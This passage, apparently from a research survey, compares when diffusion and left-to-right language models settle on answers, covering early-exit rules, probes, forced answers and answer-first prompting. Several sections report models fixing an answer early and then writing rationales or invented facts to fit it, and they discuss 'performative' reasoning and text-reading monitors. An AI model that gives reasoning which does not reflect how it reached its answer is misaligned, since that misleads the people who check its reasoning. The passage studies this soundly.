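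Random order also produces some early matches automatically. By the halfway step, it has committed half of the canvas, so a one-token answer has a 50% chance of already being in place. Committed tokens never change, and the count includes only runs with a correct final answer, so every run whose answer is in place by then counts as a match. At a quarter of the steps, the chance is 25%. The measured 88.5% is far above that, so the effect is real, but the automatic matches inflate it.

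The two orders also differ in block size. With blocks of 32, the first 128 steps fill the left half of the canvas and leave the right half blank, whereas with one block of 256 they fill in half of the tokens across the whole canvas, including around the answer. The gap between 24.2% and 97.2% therefore reflects both the selection rule and the block size, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

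Without the suffix, the model must predict where the answer will appear as well as what it is. Li and colleagues describe the suffix as an anchor that settles the format, so part of the increase from 24.2% to 75.8% may come from fixing the answer's location. In one problem they traced step by step, the correct answer became the stable top prediction at step 119 without the suffix and at step 88 with it.

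In another of their examples, the question is how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 blue bolts and half that much white. Halfway through the run, the answer, 3, was in place while the calculation 2/2 = 1 was still masked. But the visible text already included the fact that the robe takes 2 blue bolts and half as much white, so the model had skipped just one easy division.

### A first match can still change

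The runs that Li and colleagues left out include some in which the model reached the correct answer but ended with a wrong one. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) counted such runs in *Time Is a Feature*, using LLaDA-8B on GSM8K with 128 positions and 64 steps. The final answer was correct in 68.5% of cases, but a correct answer appeared at some step in 80.5%. In one run, the model had the correct answer, 25, at step 55 but ended with 2.

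The 80.5% is generous because it gives the model 64 chances per problem and counts lucky guesses that lasted a single step. Wang and colleagues tried to recover the lost answers with a vote over all the steps, weighted toward later ones. This needs no extra passes, but it raised LLaDA's accuracy by only 1.5 points on average over their benchmarks, evidently because most of the lost answers didn't last long enough to win the vote.

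Correct runs tended to be more stable. Wang and colleagues measured stability by grouping a run's intermediate answers by meaning and computing the entropy of the groups' shares, which is zero if the answer never changes. When they used reinforcement learning to reward low entropy, without checking whether the answers were right, they reported an average improvement of 24.7% on Countdown.

A stricter measure than the first match is the point at which the answer settles. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Commit Locally, Exit Globally*, define it for each run as

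s = the smallest fraction of the run such that the extracted answer equals the final answer from there to the end.

They measured s on full LLaDA-8B runs, including those that ended in a wrong answer. On short-answer tasks, 90% of runs had settled after 4% of the steps, while on long reasoning tasks it took 96% of the steps for 90% of runs to settle. The 96% figure reflects the slowest runs, and the typical run may settle much earlier. Still, no fixed stopping point suits both kinds of task.

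### How Prophet decides to stop

Li and colleagues turned their observation into a stopping rule called Prophet. It uses logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. If the top token's logit exceeds the runner-up's by g, the top token is e^g times as probable. Prophet needs no training and works as follows:

1. Place "The answer is" near the end of the canvas, followed by masks for the answer. These masks are the answer region.
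2. At each step, compute the gap between the two largest logits at every position in the answer region, and average the gaps.
3. Compare the average with a threshold, which is 7.5 in the first third of the run, 5.0 in the second and 2.5 in the last.
4. If the average is below the threshold, commit tokens as usual and go on to the next step.
5. If it reaches the threshold, fill every remaining mask on the canvas with its most likely token and stop.

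A gap of 7.5 means that the top token is about 1,800 times as probable as the runner-up, while a gap of 2.5 means it is only 12 times as probable. The rule is strict at first, when a mistake is likely and the reasoning is mostly blank, and loosens as fewer steps are left to save. Exactly how the threshold falls seems to matter little. A threshold that fell in a straight line scored 77.4% on GSM8K with an average of 154 steps, compared with 77.9% and 160 steps for the staged one.

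Averaging the gaps can hide an uncertain token. If a two-token answer has gaps of 14 and 1, the average is 7.5 and the run can stop immediately, even though the second token is less than three times as probable as the next most likely candidate.

The next table gives accuracy with all steps and with Prophet, with the speed-up in brackets. MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande test knowledge and common sense with questions that have short answers.

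| Benchmark | LLaDA, all steps | LLaDA, Prophet | Dream, all steps | Dream, Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.1% | 54.0% (2.34×) | 67.6% | 66.1% (2.47×) |
| TruthfulQA | 34.4% | 46.1% (2.31×) | 55.6% | 53.2% (1.83×) |
| WinoGrande | 73.8% | 70.5% (1.71×) | 62.5% | 62.0% (1.45×) |
| GSM8K | 77.1% | 77.9% (1.63×) | 75.3% | 75.2% (1.71×) |
| HumanEval | 30.5% | 30.5% (1.20×) | 54.9% | 55.5% (1.44×) |
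| MBPP | 37.6% | 37.4% (1.35×) | 54.0% | 54.6% (1.33×) |
| Countdown | 15.3% | 15.3% (2.67×) | 14.6% | 14.6% (2.37×) |
| Sudoku | 35.0% | 38.0% (2.46×) | 89.0% | 89.0% (3.40×) |

Stopping early mostly preserves accuracy. It cuts the fewest decoding steps on code, where the answer is the body of the function and almost every token matters. GSM8K scoring checks only the final number, so accuracy can't reveal damage to the reasoning that Prophet fills in all at once, though Li and colleagues saw no significant loss of fluency in it.

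Prophet's gain on GSM8K is modest compared with simpler methods. A plain run with 128 steps, or two tokens per step, scored 76.2%, less than two points below Prophet, which took 160 steps. Adding Prophet to Fast-dLLM, which commits several tokens per step and reuses earlier computations, raised the speed-up from 6.82 to 7.66 times. This is a further gain of 12%, compared with 63% for Prophet alone, although Li and colleagues call the effect multiplicative. Prophet adds less here because Fast-dLLM has already removed most of the passes that an early exit could skip.

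Early exit helps accuracy most when the decoding order is bad. With 128 positions and blocks of 32, Prophet raised LLaDA's score on GSM8K from 71.3% to 72.7%. With a single block of 128, which leaves the decoding order unrestricted, it raised the score from 33.1% to 52.2%. In that setting, stopping early often gave a better answer than the full run would have.

### Reserving a place for the answer

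Horvitz and colleagues developed a similar method, which they call reasoning-as-infilling. Before decoding starts, they divide the response into two blanks, one for the reasoning and one for the answer, and put "The answer is" between them. In their tests, they reserved ten of the 256 positions for the answer.

The stopping rule uses entropy. The network gives a separate distribution for each answer position, so nobody can read off the uncertainty of the answer as a whole, but the sum over positions is an upper bound:

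H(answer | visible tokens) ≤ Σ H(token at position j | visible tokens), where the sum runs over the answer positions.

The difference between the two sides is the total correlation of the answer tokens. The rule stops the run when the sum falls below a limit γ. The sum can be higher than the actual uncertainty but never lower, so the rule may stop the run later than necessary. A single uncertain position also keeps the sum high, even when an average would hide it.

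When the rule stops a run, the decoder samples the answer tokens from their joint distribution instead of filling them all in one pass, and it leaves the rest of the reasoning blank. One GSM8K problem asks what Janet earns from her ducks' eggs, and the correct answer is $18. With γ = 0.5, LLaDA stopped partway through its first step and answered 18. With γ = 0.7, it stopped after writing only "To determine" and still answered 18. When the researchers forced an answer before LLaDA had written any reasoning, it gave 14.

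The table shows accuracy with and without early exit, using the pre-filled phrase in both cases. Speed-ups over one token per step are in brackets. The threshold rows use a confidence threshold of 0.9.

| Model and sampler | GSM8K, no exit | GSM8K, early exit | MATH-500, no exit | MATH-500, early exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, one token per step | 79.4% | 78.6% (1.3×) | 33.4% | 31.9% (1.2×) |
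| LLaDA, threshold | 79.0% (3.3×) | 78.9% (4.0×) | 33.2% (2.7×) | 31.8% (3.0×) |
| Dream, one token per step | 79.8% | 76.7% (1.1×) | 35.6% | 33.2% (1.0×) |
| Dream, threshold | 78.0% (2.2×) | 74.6% (2.5×) | 32.0% (2.2×) | 30.8% (2.5×) |

For LLaDA on GSM8K, the loss of 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. It is also smaller than the gain from adding the phrase, since LLaDA scored 76.6% without it. Dream loses about three points and gains almost no speed. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that this may be because Dream was derived from an autoregressive model. That would make sense if Dream's answers settle late, but Li and colleagues sped Dream up as much as they did LLaDA on the same benchmark, so the problem may be this stopping rule or its settings.

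Horvitz and colleagues also ran Prophet with its published settings on LLaDA. On GSM8K, Prophet scored 74.3% at 1.56 times the full run's speed, and the entropy rule scored 74.8% at 1.55 times, both about four points below the full run's 78.8%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Prophet hardly ever stopped early and scored 72.2% at 1.02 times the speed. The entropy rule scored 76.2% at 1.86 times, above the full run's 72.3%. The comparison slightly favours the entropy rule because the researchers used different entropy limits for each test (0.05 to 0.2 on GSM8K and 1.0 to 1.4 on CommonsenseQA), while Prophet kept its published thresholds.

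### Wrong answers that come first

An answer that settles early can still be wrong. To test the effect of free order, Horvitz and colleagues decoded 500 GSM8K problems on a canvas of 128 positions, always committing the token with the lowest entropy. They counted the non-padding tokens in each response and recorded the step at which the answer appeared.

| Order | LLaDA: accuracy | Tokens | Answer step | Dream: accuracy | Tokens | Answer step |
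|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 79.0% | 115 | 84 | 76.4% | 105 | 78 |
| Blocks of 32 | 76.8% | 112 | 83 | 77.6% | 103 | 76 |
| Unrestricted | 53.4% | 75 | 17 | 34.2% | 24 | 19 |

Unrestricted decoding moves LLaDA's answer from step 84 to step 17 and lowers its score by 26 points. Dream's score drops even more, but Dream writes only 24 tokens, so most of its responses must have little or no reasoning, which is the padding problem again. Judging by the gains Berrayana and colleagues got from suppressing end-of-text tokens, padding can explain most of Dream's loss but only part of LLaDA's.

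When Horvitz and colleagues read the unrestricted samples, they found that the models often wrote a wrong answer first and then a rationale for it. They give no count, but one of their examples is unusually clear. Kylar wants to buy 16 glasses at $5 each, and every second glass costs 60% of the price. The correct total is 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64. LLaDA's run went as follows:

- By step 10, the end of the canvas read "Solution: 48", with nearly everything before it blank.
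- By step 20, the model had added a sum that gives this total, $30 + $18 = 48.
- In the remaining steps, it wrote calculations that give 30 and 18. It priced eight full-price glasses as 6 × $5 = $30, and eight discounted glasses as 5 × $3.60 = $18.

Both lines concern eight glasses, and neither multiplication fits its line. The multiplications make sense only as ways to reach numbers already on the canvas. Someone reading the finished text would think that two multiplication errors had led to the wrong total. Experiments that hold back the answer test whether committing to it early causes such errors or only occurs alongside them.

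A stopping rule based on confidence would not help here, because the model's confidence in 48 was high from the start. Li and colleagues argue that such cases are rare. In their GSM8K runs, wrong answers mostly changed for the last time in the final 20% of steps, so Prophet would seldom stop on them. However, they compare the last change of wrong answers with the first appearance of correct ones. The first appearance can never come after the last change, so correct answers would look earlier even if both kinds behaved alike.

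### Reasoning written for a known answer

The same tendency is useful when the answer already in place is correct. Horvitz and colleagues took the 1,419 of 7,473 GSM8K training problems that LLaDA got wrong, put the correct answer on the canvas, and let the model fill in the reasoning. An autoregressive model can't condition on later text this way, so it needs the answer as a hint in the prompt.

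In one problem, Ms. Warren walks at 2 mph for 30 minutes after a run. LLaDA had first calculated the walk as 2 miles, but with the correct total of 3 miles in place, it correctly calculated 1 mile. In another, Tommy needs 48 pounds of flour, sold in 10-pound bags, and the correct cost is $50. LLaDA wrote that he needs four bags, which cost $40, and then ended with the given answer of 50. GPT-4o, as judge, accepted 43% of the explanations. On a subset of 1,000 problems, it accepted 44.1% of those written around the answer and 37.0% of those written from a hint in the prompt. For the base model, the acceptance rates were 33.9% and 13.5%.

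Such explanations are useful training data despite their errors. Horvitz and colleagues had LLaDA's base model write explanations for the whole training set, then fine-tuned it on them. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 51.2% to 66.1%. Fine-tuning on human-written explanations raised it to 64.6%, about the same given the size of the test. The model trained on its own explanations also lost less accuracy from early exit. It still scored 64.7% at 1.5 times the speed, while the model trained on human-written explanations fell to 58.9% at 1.4 times.

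### Later stopping rules

Prophet's results depend heavily on who ran it. Two later papers, *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules* (Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Just on Time* (Kohut, Shykula and colleagues, 2026), propose their own methods and test Prophet as a baseline. The table lists the published results on GSM8K.

| Tested by | Model | All steps | Prophet | Speed-up |
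|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | LLaDA | 77.1% | 77.9% | 1.63× |
| Horvitz and colleagues | LLaDA | 78.8% | 74.3% | 1.56× |
| Kohut and colleagues | LLaDA | 74.5% | 64.4% | 2.74× |
| Li and colleagues | Dream | 75.3% | 75.2% | 1.71× |
| Kohut and colleagues | Dream | 81.1% | 68.6% | 2.79× |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Dream | 79.9% | 26.7% | 7.81× |

The large losses come with large speed-ups, so the rule stopped much sooner in those tests. Different settings probably explain some of this. Kohut and colleagues used the thresholds in the main text of Li and colleagues' paper (7.5, 5.0 and 2.5), but that paper's appendix lists stricter ones for GSM8K (8.0, 5.0 and 3.5). The prompts and the definition of the answer region may also differ.

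Mohamed and colleagues blame the small answer region. A short burst of confidence there can end the run while the rest of the response is unresolved. On long outputs this is disastrous, and Prophet's score for summarising news articles with Dream fell from 24.4 to 2.8. Their own method, SchED, changes three things. It averages the logit gap over the whole response, it adds no suffix, and it lowers the threshold smoothly. One version uses

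threshold = low + (high − low) · e^(−kp),

where p is the fraction of steps completed and k sets how fast the threshold falls.

On the instruction-tuned Dream, lowering the threshold linearly from 7.5 to 2.5 kept GSM8K at 79.8% and doubled the speed. Over ten benchmarks, the average score stayed the same and the average speed-up was 3.8 times, or 2.4 times without one multiple-choice test that ran 16 times faster. The method can also reduce accuracy. When the threshold fell very fast towards zero, Dream's GSM8K score dropped to 33.0%. On the two versions of LLaDA, even the cautious linear schedule lowered GSM8K scores by about 9 and 15 points at roughly twice the speed.

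Kohut and colleagues drop the single decision for the whole canvas. Their method, Just on Time, commits each token once its probability is enough times higher than the runner-up's. It therefore belongs with the samplers that commit several tokens per step, although they call it early stopping. For Dream, the required ratio is 90 in the middle of a blank stretch and lower near committed text:

required ratio = 90 − 89φ.

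Here φ ranges from 0, when no nearby tokens are committed, to 1, when the tokens on both sides are committed. The nearest neighbours count most. A masked position with committed tokens on its left and masked tokens on its right has φ = 0.5 and needs a ratio of 45.5.

They also prove a limit on how often such a token would have changed. Suppose the top token is τ times as probable as the runner-up, and one of the two is right. The runner-up then has a share of 1/(1 + τ) of their combined probability. If the network's probabilities are accurate, new context can raise or lower this share but doesn't change it on average. The chance that the runner-up ever draws level, with a share of one half, is therefore at most 2/(1 + τ). For τ = 90 that is 2.2%, and for τ = 45.5 it is 4.3%. The proof doesn't cover a network that is confidently wrong.

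Dream's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 81.1% to 78.8% at 5.5 times the speed, and LLaDA's fell from 74.5% to 73.4% at 3.75 times. Some of the errors began with a single token. For a recipe that makes 32 ounces of sauce from half as many ounces of tomatoes, Dream committed "× 2" where full decoding had written "/2", and the rest of the solution followed from it. In another problem about gold and silver coins, it gave an intermediate result, the number of silver coins, as the answer. Kohut and colleagues saw the same kinds of error under full decoding.

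Among 500 GSM8K problems, Dream got 30% wrong in the fifth with the smallest speed-ups and 7% wrong in the fifth with the largest. Problems on which the model can commit many tokens early are mostly easy, so the high accuracy of fast runs is weak evidence that stopping early would be safe on harder problems.

The rule that Lee and colleagues propose relies on the run's own history. It stops when the model is confident in the answer and the answer has stayed the same for enough steps in a row:

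steps unchanged ≥ max(minimum wait, γ · number of changes so far).

With γ = 2, an answer that has changed six times must stay unchanged for twelve steps. Lee and colleagues combine this rule with a sampler that commits several tokens per step, and report speed-ups of 2.6 to 18.6 times across twelve tasks, with scores close to those of full decoding. Early exit accounts for most of the speed-up on short-answer tasks, while the sampler contributes more on reasoning and code, where answers settle late.

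## When left-to-right models settle on an answer

An autoregressive model that reasons before answering always writes its answer last, but the answer may settle much earlier. If such a model would give the same answer before and after its reasoning, early settling in a diffusion model may have little to do with diffusion. Researchers have looked for early settling in autoregressive models by reading the model's internal state and by cutting its reasoning short.

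### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on yes-or-no questions. The models had to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport is plausible, and whether a conclusion follows from a described ordering. Every prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon was the last token before the reasoning.

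At that colon, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Cox and colleagues used them to build a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's eventual answer:

1. Let the model reason and answer 500 training questions, and record its activations at the colon.
2. Average the activations for the questions it answered "yes", and subtract the average for those it answered "no". The result is a direction, w.
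3. On 500 new questions, measure how closely the activations at the colon point along w. The closer they are, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes".

The table gives each probe's AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" question gets a higher score than a random "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The last column shows the model's own accuracy on the logic task.

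| Model | Anachronisms | Social norms | Sports | Logic | Logic accuracy without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 | 62.4% → 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 | 65.4% → 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 | 64.2% → 67.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 | 72.4% → 83.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 | 78.4% → 88.6% |

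On three of the tasks, the probe can usually predict the answer before the model writes any reasoning. Cox and colleagues attribute the probe's weaker results on logic to the models working out those answers as they reason, since reasoning also helps most on logic. This explanation fits the differences between tasks but not between models. On logic, the probe predicts answers best for Gemma 2 9B, which gains the most from reasoning, and worst for Gemma 2 2B, which gains nothing.

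A model may not need its reasoning even when a probe predicts its answer poorly. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct responses, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer again. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. On logic, Qwen 2.5 3B never changed its answer, although its probe scored only 0.690. The probe reads one layer at one position, but the model can use all its layers and a few more tokens before it answers.

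To test whether the direction w affects the answer, they added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt, a technique called steering. They steered the models away from answers the models had originally got right. As a control, they steered equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers than the control for every model and task. The share of answers changed by the control tended to level off near 50%, as expected if the disruption had reduced the model to guessing. One weakness is that the steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer token directly.

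Some steered models made up facts to support the new answer. One stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. An automated judge examined 200 steered responses with wrong answers and found 47 in which false premises supported the answer, 40 in which the premises were true but the answer didn't follow, and 108 in which the premises were false and the answer didn't follow. The Messi response resembles LLaDA's sums for Kylar's glasses, except that here the researchers imposed the wrong answer.

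These results may not carry over to models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. On one such model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, the probes were considerably weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than the control did.

### Cutting the reasoning short

A forced answer requires no probe. The experimenter stops the model partway through its reasoning and tells it to answer immediately. Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, did this after every step of the reasoning and defined the commitment point as

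c = the smallest t such that the forced answer after step t is correct.

At the commitment point, no answer token is in the text yet, so the model hasn't committed anything in the sense used for diffusion models. In one GSM8K problem, Polly throws a javelin at a dragon, and the question is how far outside its reach she can stand. After the first step, the forced answer was 1,200 feet, the range of her throw. The second step subtracted the dragon's reach of 1,000 feet, and the forced answer became 200, which is correct. The commitment point is therefore step 2, and step 3 only restated the result. In a problem about Post-it notes, the forced answer at step 0 was 80, a number copied from the question, and the correct answer, 163, first appeared at step 6.

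Parekh and Goyal used these labels to train a probe that detects reasoning written after the commitment point, and used it to compare tasks. The probe flagged 0.6% of solutions on GSM8K, 1.6% on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Redux and 26.7% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. On tasks that require calling software tools, it flagged an average of 52.7% of the planning blocks in each response. These rates are a poor guide to when the correct answer first appears. On the first three benchmarks, the probe gives each solution a single score and flags it only if the score is at least 0.9. Lowering the cutoff to 0.05 raises the rates to 6.0% on GSM8K and 48.9% on LiveCodeBench.

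Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, provide more direct figures. They made each model answer before reasoning and again after every sentence of reasoning, then recorded where its answer last changed. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B and for GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting. The "after last change" columns give the share of reasoning tokens written after that point, apparently only for questions where the answer changed at least once.

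| Task | Qwen3-4B: never changed | After last change | GPT-OSS-20B: never changed | After last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% | 41.3% | 87.3% | 53.1% |
| Multiple choice | 58.6% | 35.7% | 56.1% | 47.0% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% | 64.7% | 74.7% | 19.4% |
| Mathematics | 19.4% | 42.6% | 9.9% | 39.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, Qwen3-4B's answers change in only 32% of queries. This average combines tool selection, where answers almost never change, with mathematics, where about four in five do. It also appears to leave out brief flips, which occurred about three times per problem on mathematics and twice on multiple choice.

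Stopping Qwen3-4B before any reasoning lowered its accuracy by 14.6 points on multiple choice and 60.3 points on mathematics. Much of the reasoning on mathematics therefore affects the answer, even if the last two-fifths often doesn't. Datta and colleagues also trained a probe to detect when the answer had settled. Stopping when the probe detected this reduced reasoning tokens on mathematics by 41% and accuracy by 2.6 points.

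Left-to-right models can also settle on wrong answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, the forced answer never changed on 39.2% of questions, but overall accuracy was only 5.2%. Parekh and Goyal's definition counts only correct answers, but that includes lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a random guess before any reasoning is right a quarter of the time, and the commitment point stays at that guess even if the model's answer later changes.

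### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with forced answers on two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. It used two multiple-choice tests with four options per question, MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

Ordinary linear probes did little better than chance on this task, because a single token partway through a long text seldom carries the answer. Boppana and colleagues instead trained attention probes, which combine the activations of all the tokens so far and learn which ones to weight most. They also asked another language model, the monitor, whether the text of the partial reasoning had indicated an answer yet.

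On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start, well before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's rate differed from the monitor's by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux but by only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where the answer became predictable from the text about as fast as from the activations. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions was weaker.

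How early a probe can read the answer also depends on the model's size. Boppana and colleagues ran the same test on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. On MMLU-Redux, the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Results were similar across the models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the answer was readable earliest in the full DeepSeek-R1. This may help explain why Parekh and Goyal's probe flagged so little on MMLU-Redux, since they used a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

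Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" if the model is already confident in an answer but keeps reasoning without revealing it. Some of that reasoning may still be a useful check. On a question about Python, the probe was about 90% confident in an answer that would be right for Python 2. At step 38 the model noted that the question specified Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed to the correct option. Reconsiderations and other changes of direction were about twice as common in responses where the probe was not highly confident throughout as in those where it was (0.045 against 0.020 per step), so they usually seem to reflect real uncertainty.

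### Comparing the two kinds of model

Once a diffusion model commits to an answer, that answer is permanent and visible to every later step. A probe of an autoregressive model, by contrast, only predicts a token the model has not yet written, and further reasoning can still change the answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning with a version edited to imply the opposite answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms, even though the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly.

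A forced answer is closer to what a diffusion model predicts at its masked answer positions. The table pairs each measurement with its nearest counterpart.

| Left-to-right model | Diffusion model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Answer written | Answer committed | Reading order fixes the first, while the decoding rule determines the second |
| First correct forced answer (Parekh and Goyal) | First correct prediction at the answer positions (Li and colleagues) | Forcing an answer adds an instruction and interrupts the reasoning |
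| Last change in the forced answer (Datta and colleagues) | Last change in the predicted answer (Lee and colleagues) | One counts sentences or tokens, the other denoising steps |
| Probe of the activations | No counterpart in the experiments above | A probe is a separate classifier that needs training |

Some diffusion studies use a looser test of settling. In *CAI-DLLM* (2026), a token counts as stable once its top prediction has stayed the same for three steps in a row. Datta and colleagues similarly filter out brief flips by accepting a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences.

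Even the closest pairs measure progress differently for the two kinds of model. Halfway through its reasoning, an autoregressive model has finished the first half of the text, while a diffusion model halfway through its steps may have filled in tokens scattered across the whole output, including some from the end of the solution. The amount of computation also differs. Yeom and colleagues point out that an answer committed after a few denoising steps may reflect several full passes over the question, so it isn't necessarily a guess made without calculation. Early answer convergence in LLaDA therefore can't show that diffusion models settle earlier than autoregressive ones, even when the percentages look higher.

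None of these studies measures settling in both kinds of model with the same method. Yu and colleagues gave both the same answer-first prompts, but compared accuracy under different output orders. Horvitz and colleagues came closer with a score for partial reasoning:

score = Σ log p(correct token at answer position j | question and reasoning so far), where the sum runs over the answer positions.

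LLaDA wrote solutions to the GSM8K test problems from left to right. Horvitz and colleagues computed this score at intermediate points in the solutions, using LLaDA and two autoregressive models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They then checked how well each model's scores predicted whether LLaDA's final answer would be correct. Early and midway through the reasoning, LLaDA's scores were much better predictors than those of the autoregressive models, which were only weakly informative until late.

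This doesn't mean that the autoregressive models settled later, because they were scoring LLaDA's solutions, while LLaDA was scoring its own. If Qwen could solve a problem without help, it might give the correct answer a high probability from the start, even when LLaDA was about to get it wrong. Qwen's score would then be a poor predictor of LLaDA's success because Qwen had settled early.

A fairer test would have each model write its own solutions, force it to give an answer after every sentence, and record when that answer last changed. Dream and Qwen2.5-7B would be a natural pair, since Dream started from Qwen's weights. Running Dream both from left to right and in free order would also help separate the effect of its diffusion training from that of the decoding order.

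## Asking for the answer before the reasoning

An answer-first prompt instructs a model to put its answer above its reasoning. An autoregressive model that follows the prompt has to generate the answer before any of the reasoning exists, so the reasoning can't improve it. A diffusion model can leave the answer masked, generate the reasoning below it, and then fill in the answer.

Putting the answer before the reasoning can be useful in practice. Yu and colleagues mention business writing that puts conclusions before arguments, and software that expects data fields in a fixed order. They use the term "order robustness" for a model's ability to stay accurate when the prompt reverses the order of answer and reasoning.

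### The same prompts for three models

Yu and colleagues compared two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with the autoregressive Qwen2.5-7B. The diffusion models used unrestricted, confidence-based decoding with 256 positions and 256 steps, while Qwen could generate up to 512 tokens. The temperature was zero for every model except Dream, which needed 0.1 because its output degenerated at zero.

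Putting the answer before the reasoning lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score by 2 points, Dream's by 46 and Qwen's by 67. With the answer first, LLaDA scored about 55% and Qwen about 23%. On MATH-500, Dream's score fell by 11 points and Qwen's apparently by 22. LLaDA's answer-first score there was about 20%, only slightly above Qwen's 15%.

The paper's abstract calls Qwen's 67% drop relative, but the figure is almost certainly in percentage points. A relative drop of 67% to a score of 23% would mean that Qwen normally scores about 70%. A drop of 67 points would mean that it normally scores 90%, which is close to the 91.6% that Nie and colleagues list for the same model. Qwen's relative drop is therefore closer to three quarters.

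LLaDA's small loss is less impressive than it looks, because its reasoning-first score was already low. On 247 GSM8K questions, Yeom and colleagues got 45.7% from LLaDA when they told it to write no reasoning, and 77.7% when they let it reason. Like Yu and colleagues, they used unrestricted decoding, but with a longer canvas and with the confidence of end-of-text tokens lowered. Measured against that 45.7%, reasoning added only about 10 points in Yu and colleagues' set-up, compared with 32 in Yeom and colleagues'. LLaDA therefore had little accuracy to lose in Yu and colleagues' set-up when the reasoning moved below the answer.

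LLaDA may also have committed its answers early under both prompts. Horvitz and colleagues got a similar score from LLaDA on GSM8K with unrestricted decoding, and its answer appeared early in the run. Yu and colleagues report commitment steps for two other benchmarks but not for GSM8K, so their results can't rule this out.

### A benchmark with graded arithmetic

To control difficulty more closely, Yu and colleagues built ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems. Each has a passage of about 1,000 tokens, mostly filler, with sentences such as "The secret key X is 7" hidden in it. The model has to find the values and put them into a formula. There are four difficulty levels, and the last column of the table gives each formula's result for X = 7, Y = 12, Z = 5 and W = 3.

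| Level | Formula | Range of values | Share of problems | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | 1 to 20 | 24% | 24 |
| D2 | X + Y − Z | 1 to 50 | 39% | 14 |
| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | 1 to 100 | 26% | 95 |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 1 to 100 | 11% | −159 |

The answer-first prompt calls for three labelled parts: the answer, then the reasoning, then a list of the values found. A program marks the answer right or wrong and gives the list an F1 score, which combines the share of listed values that are correct with the share of correct values that are listed. If the list is 7, 12 and 9 and the true values are 7, 12 and 5, both shares and the F1 score are two thirds. Yu and colleagues also computed these scores from the model's predictions at every denoising step, which shows when the list settles.

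With the reasoning first, Qwen answered 91.8% of the problems correctly and LLaDA 69.0%. With the answer first, Qwen fell to 29.4% and LLaDA to 57.3%, about twice Qwen's accuracy. Dream's accuracy fell by 16 points. A developer who only needs the answer to appear at the top would still do better to let Qwen reason first and have a program move the answer.

### Why hard answers commit late

Yu and colleagues attribute LLaDA's result to how confidence-based decoding picks positions. When a calculation is hard, the model spreads its probability over several possible answers, so its confidence at the answer positions is low. The decoder commits more certain tokens elsewhere first, so the answer stays masked while the rest of the response fills in, even though the answer comes first in the text.

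Under the answer-first prompt, they recorded the first step at which every token of the answer was visible. For comparison, they ran the same model strictly from left to right. The accuracies are approximate and are for confidence-based decoding.

| Level | Answer committed: confidence-based | Answer committed: left to right | Answer-first accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | step 10.1 | step 10.0 | 99% |
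| D2 | step 12.8 | step 10.1 | 55% |
| D3 | step 63.1 | step 11.9 | 35% |
| D4 | step 203.1 | step 13.4 | 1% |

From D1 to D4, the model commits to an answer 193 steps later with confidence-based decoding, but only 3.4 steps later with left-to-right decoding. The average confidence of the answer tokens falls from about 0.99 to 0.55. This average includes all 256 steps, even those after the answer is visible, when the token being predicted is already in the model's input. Early commitment therefore probably raises the average by itself.

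Answer length also contributes to the delay. In left-to-right decoding with one token per step, the step number equals the position of the last answer token, so D4 answers are about three tokens longer than D1 answers. An answer counts as committed only when all its tokens are in place, which takes longer on average when there are more tokens, but three extra tokens can hardly account for a delay of 193 steps.

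On ordinary problems, the link between difficulty and timing is much weaker. LLaDA committed its answers to the easiest MATH-500 problems at about step 49 and to the hardest at about step 72. Average confidence differed only slightly, at 0.59 for the easiest and 0.56 for the hardest.

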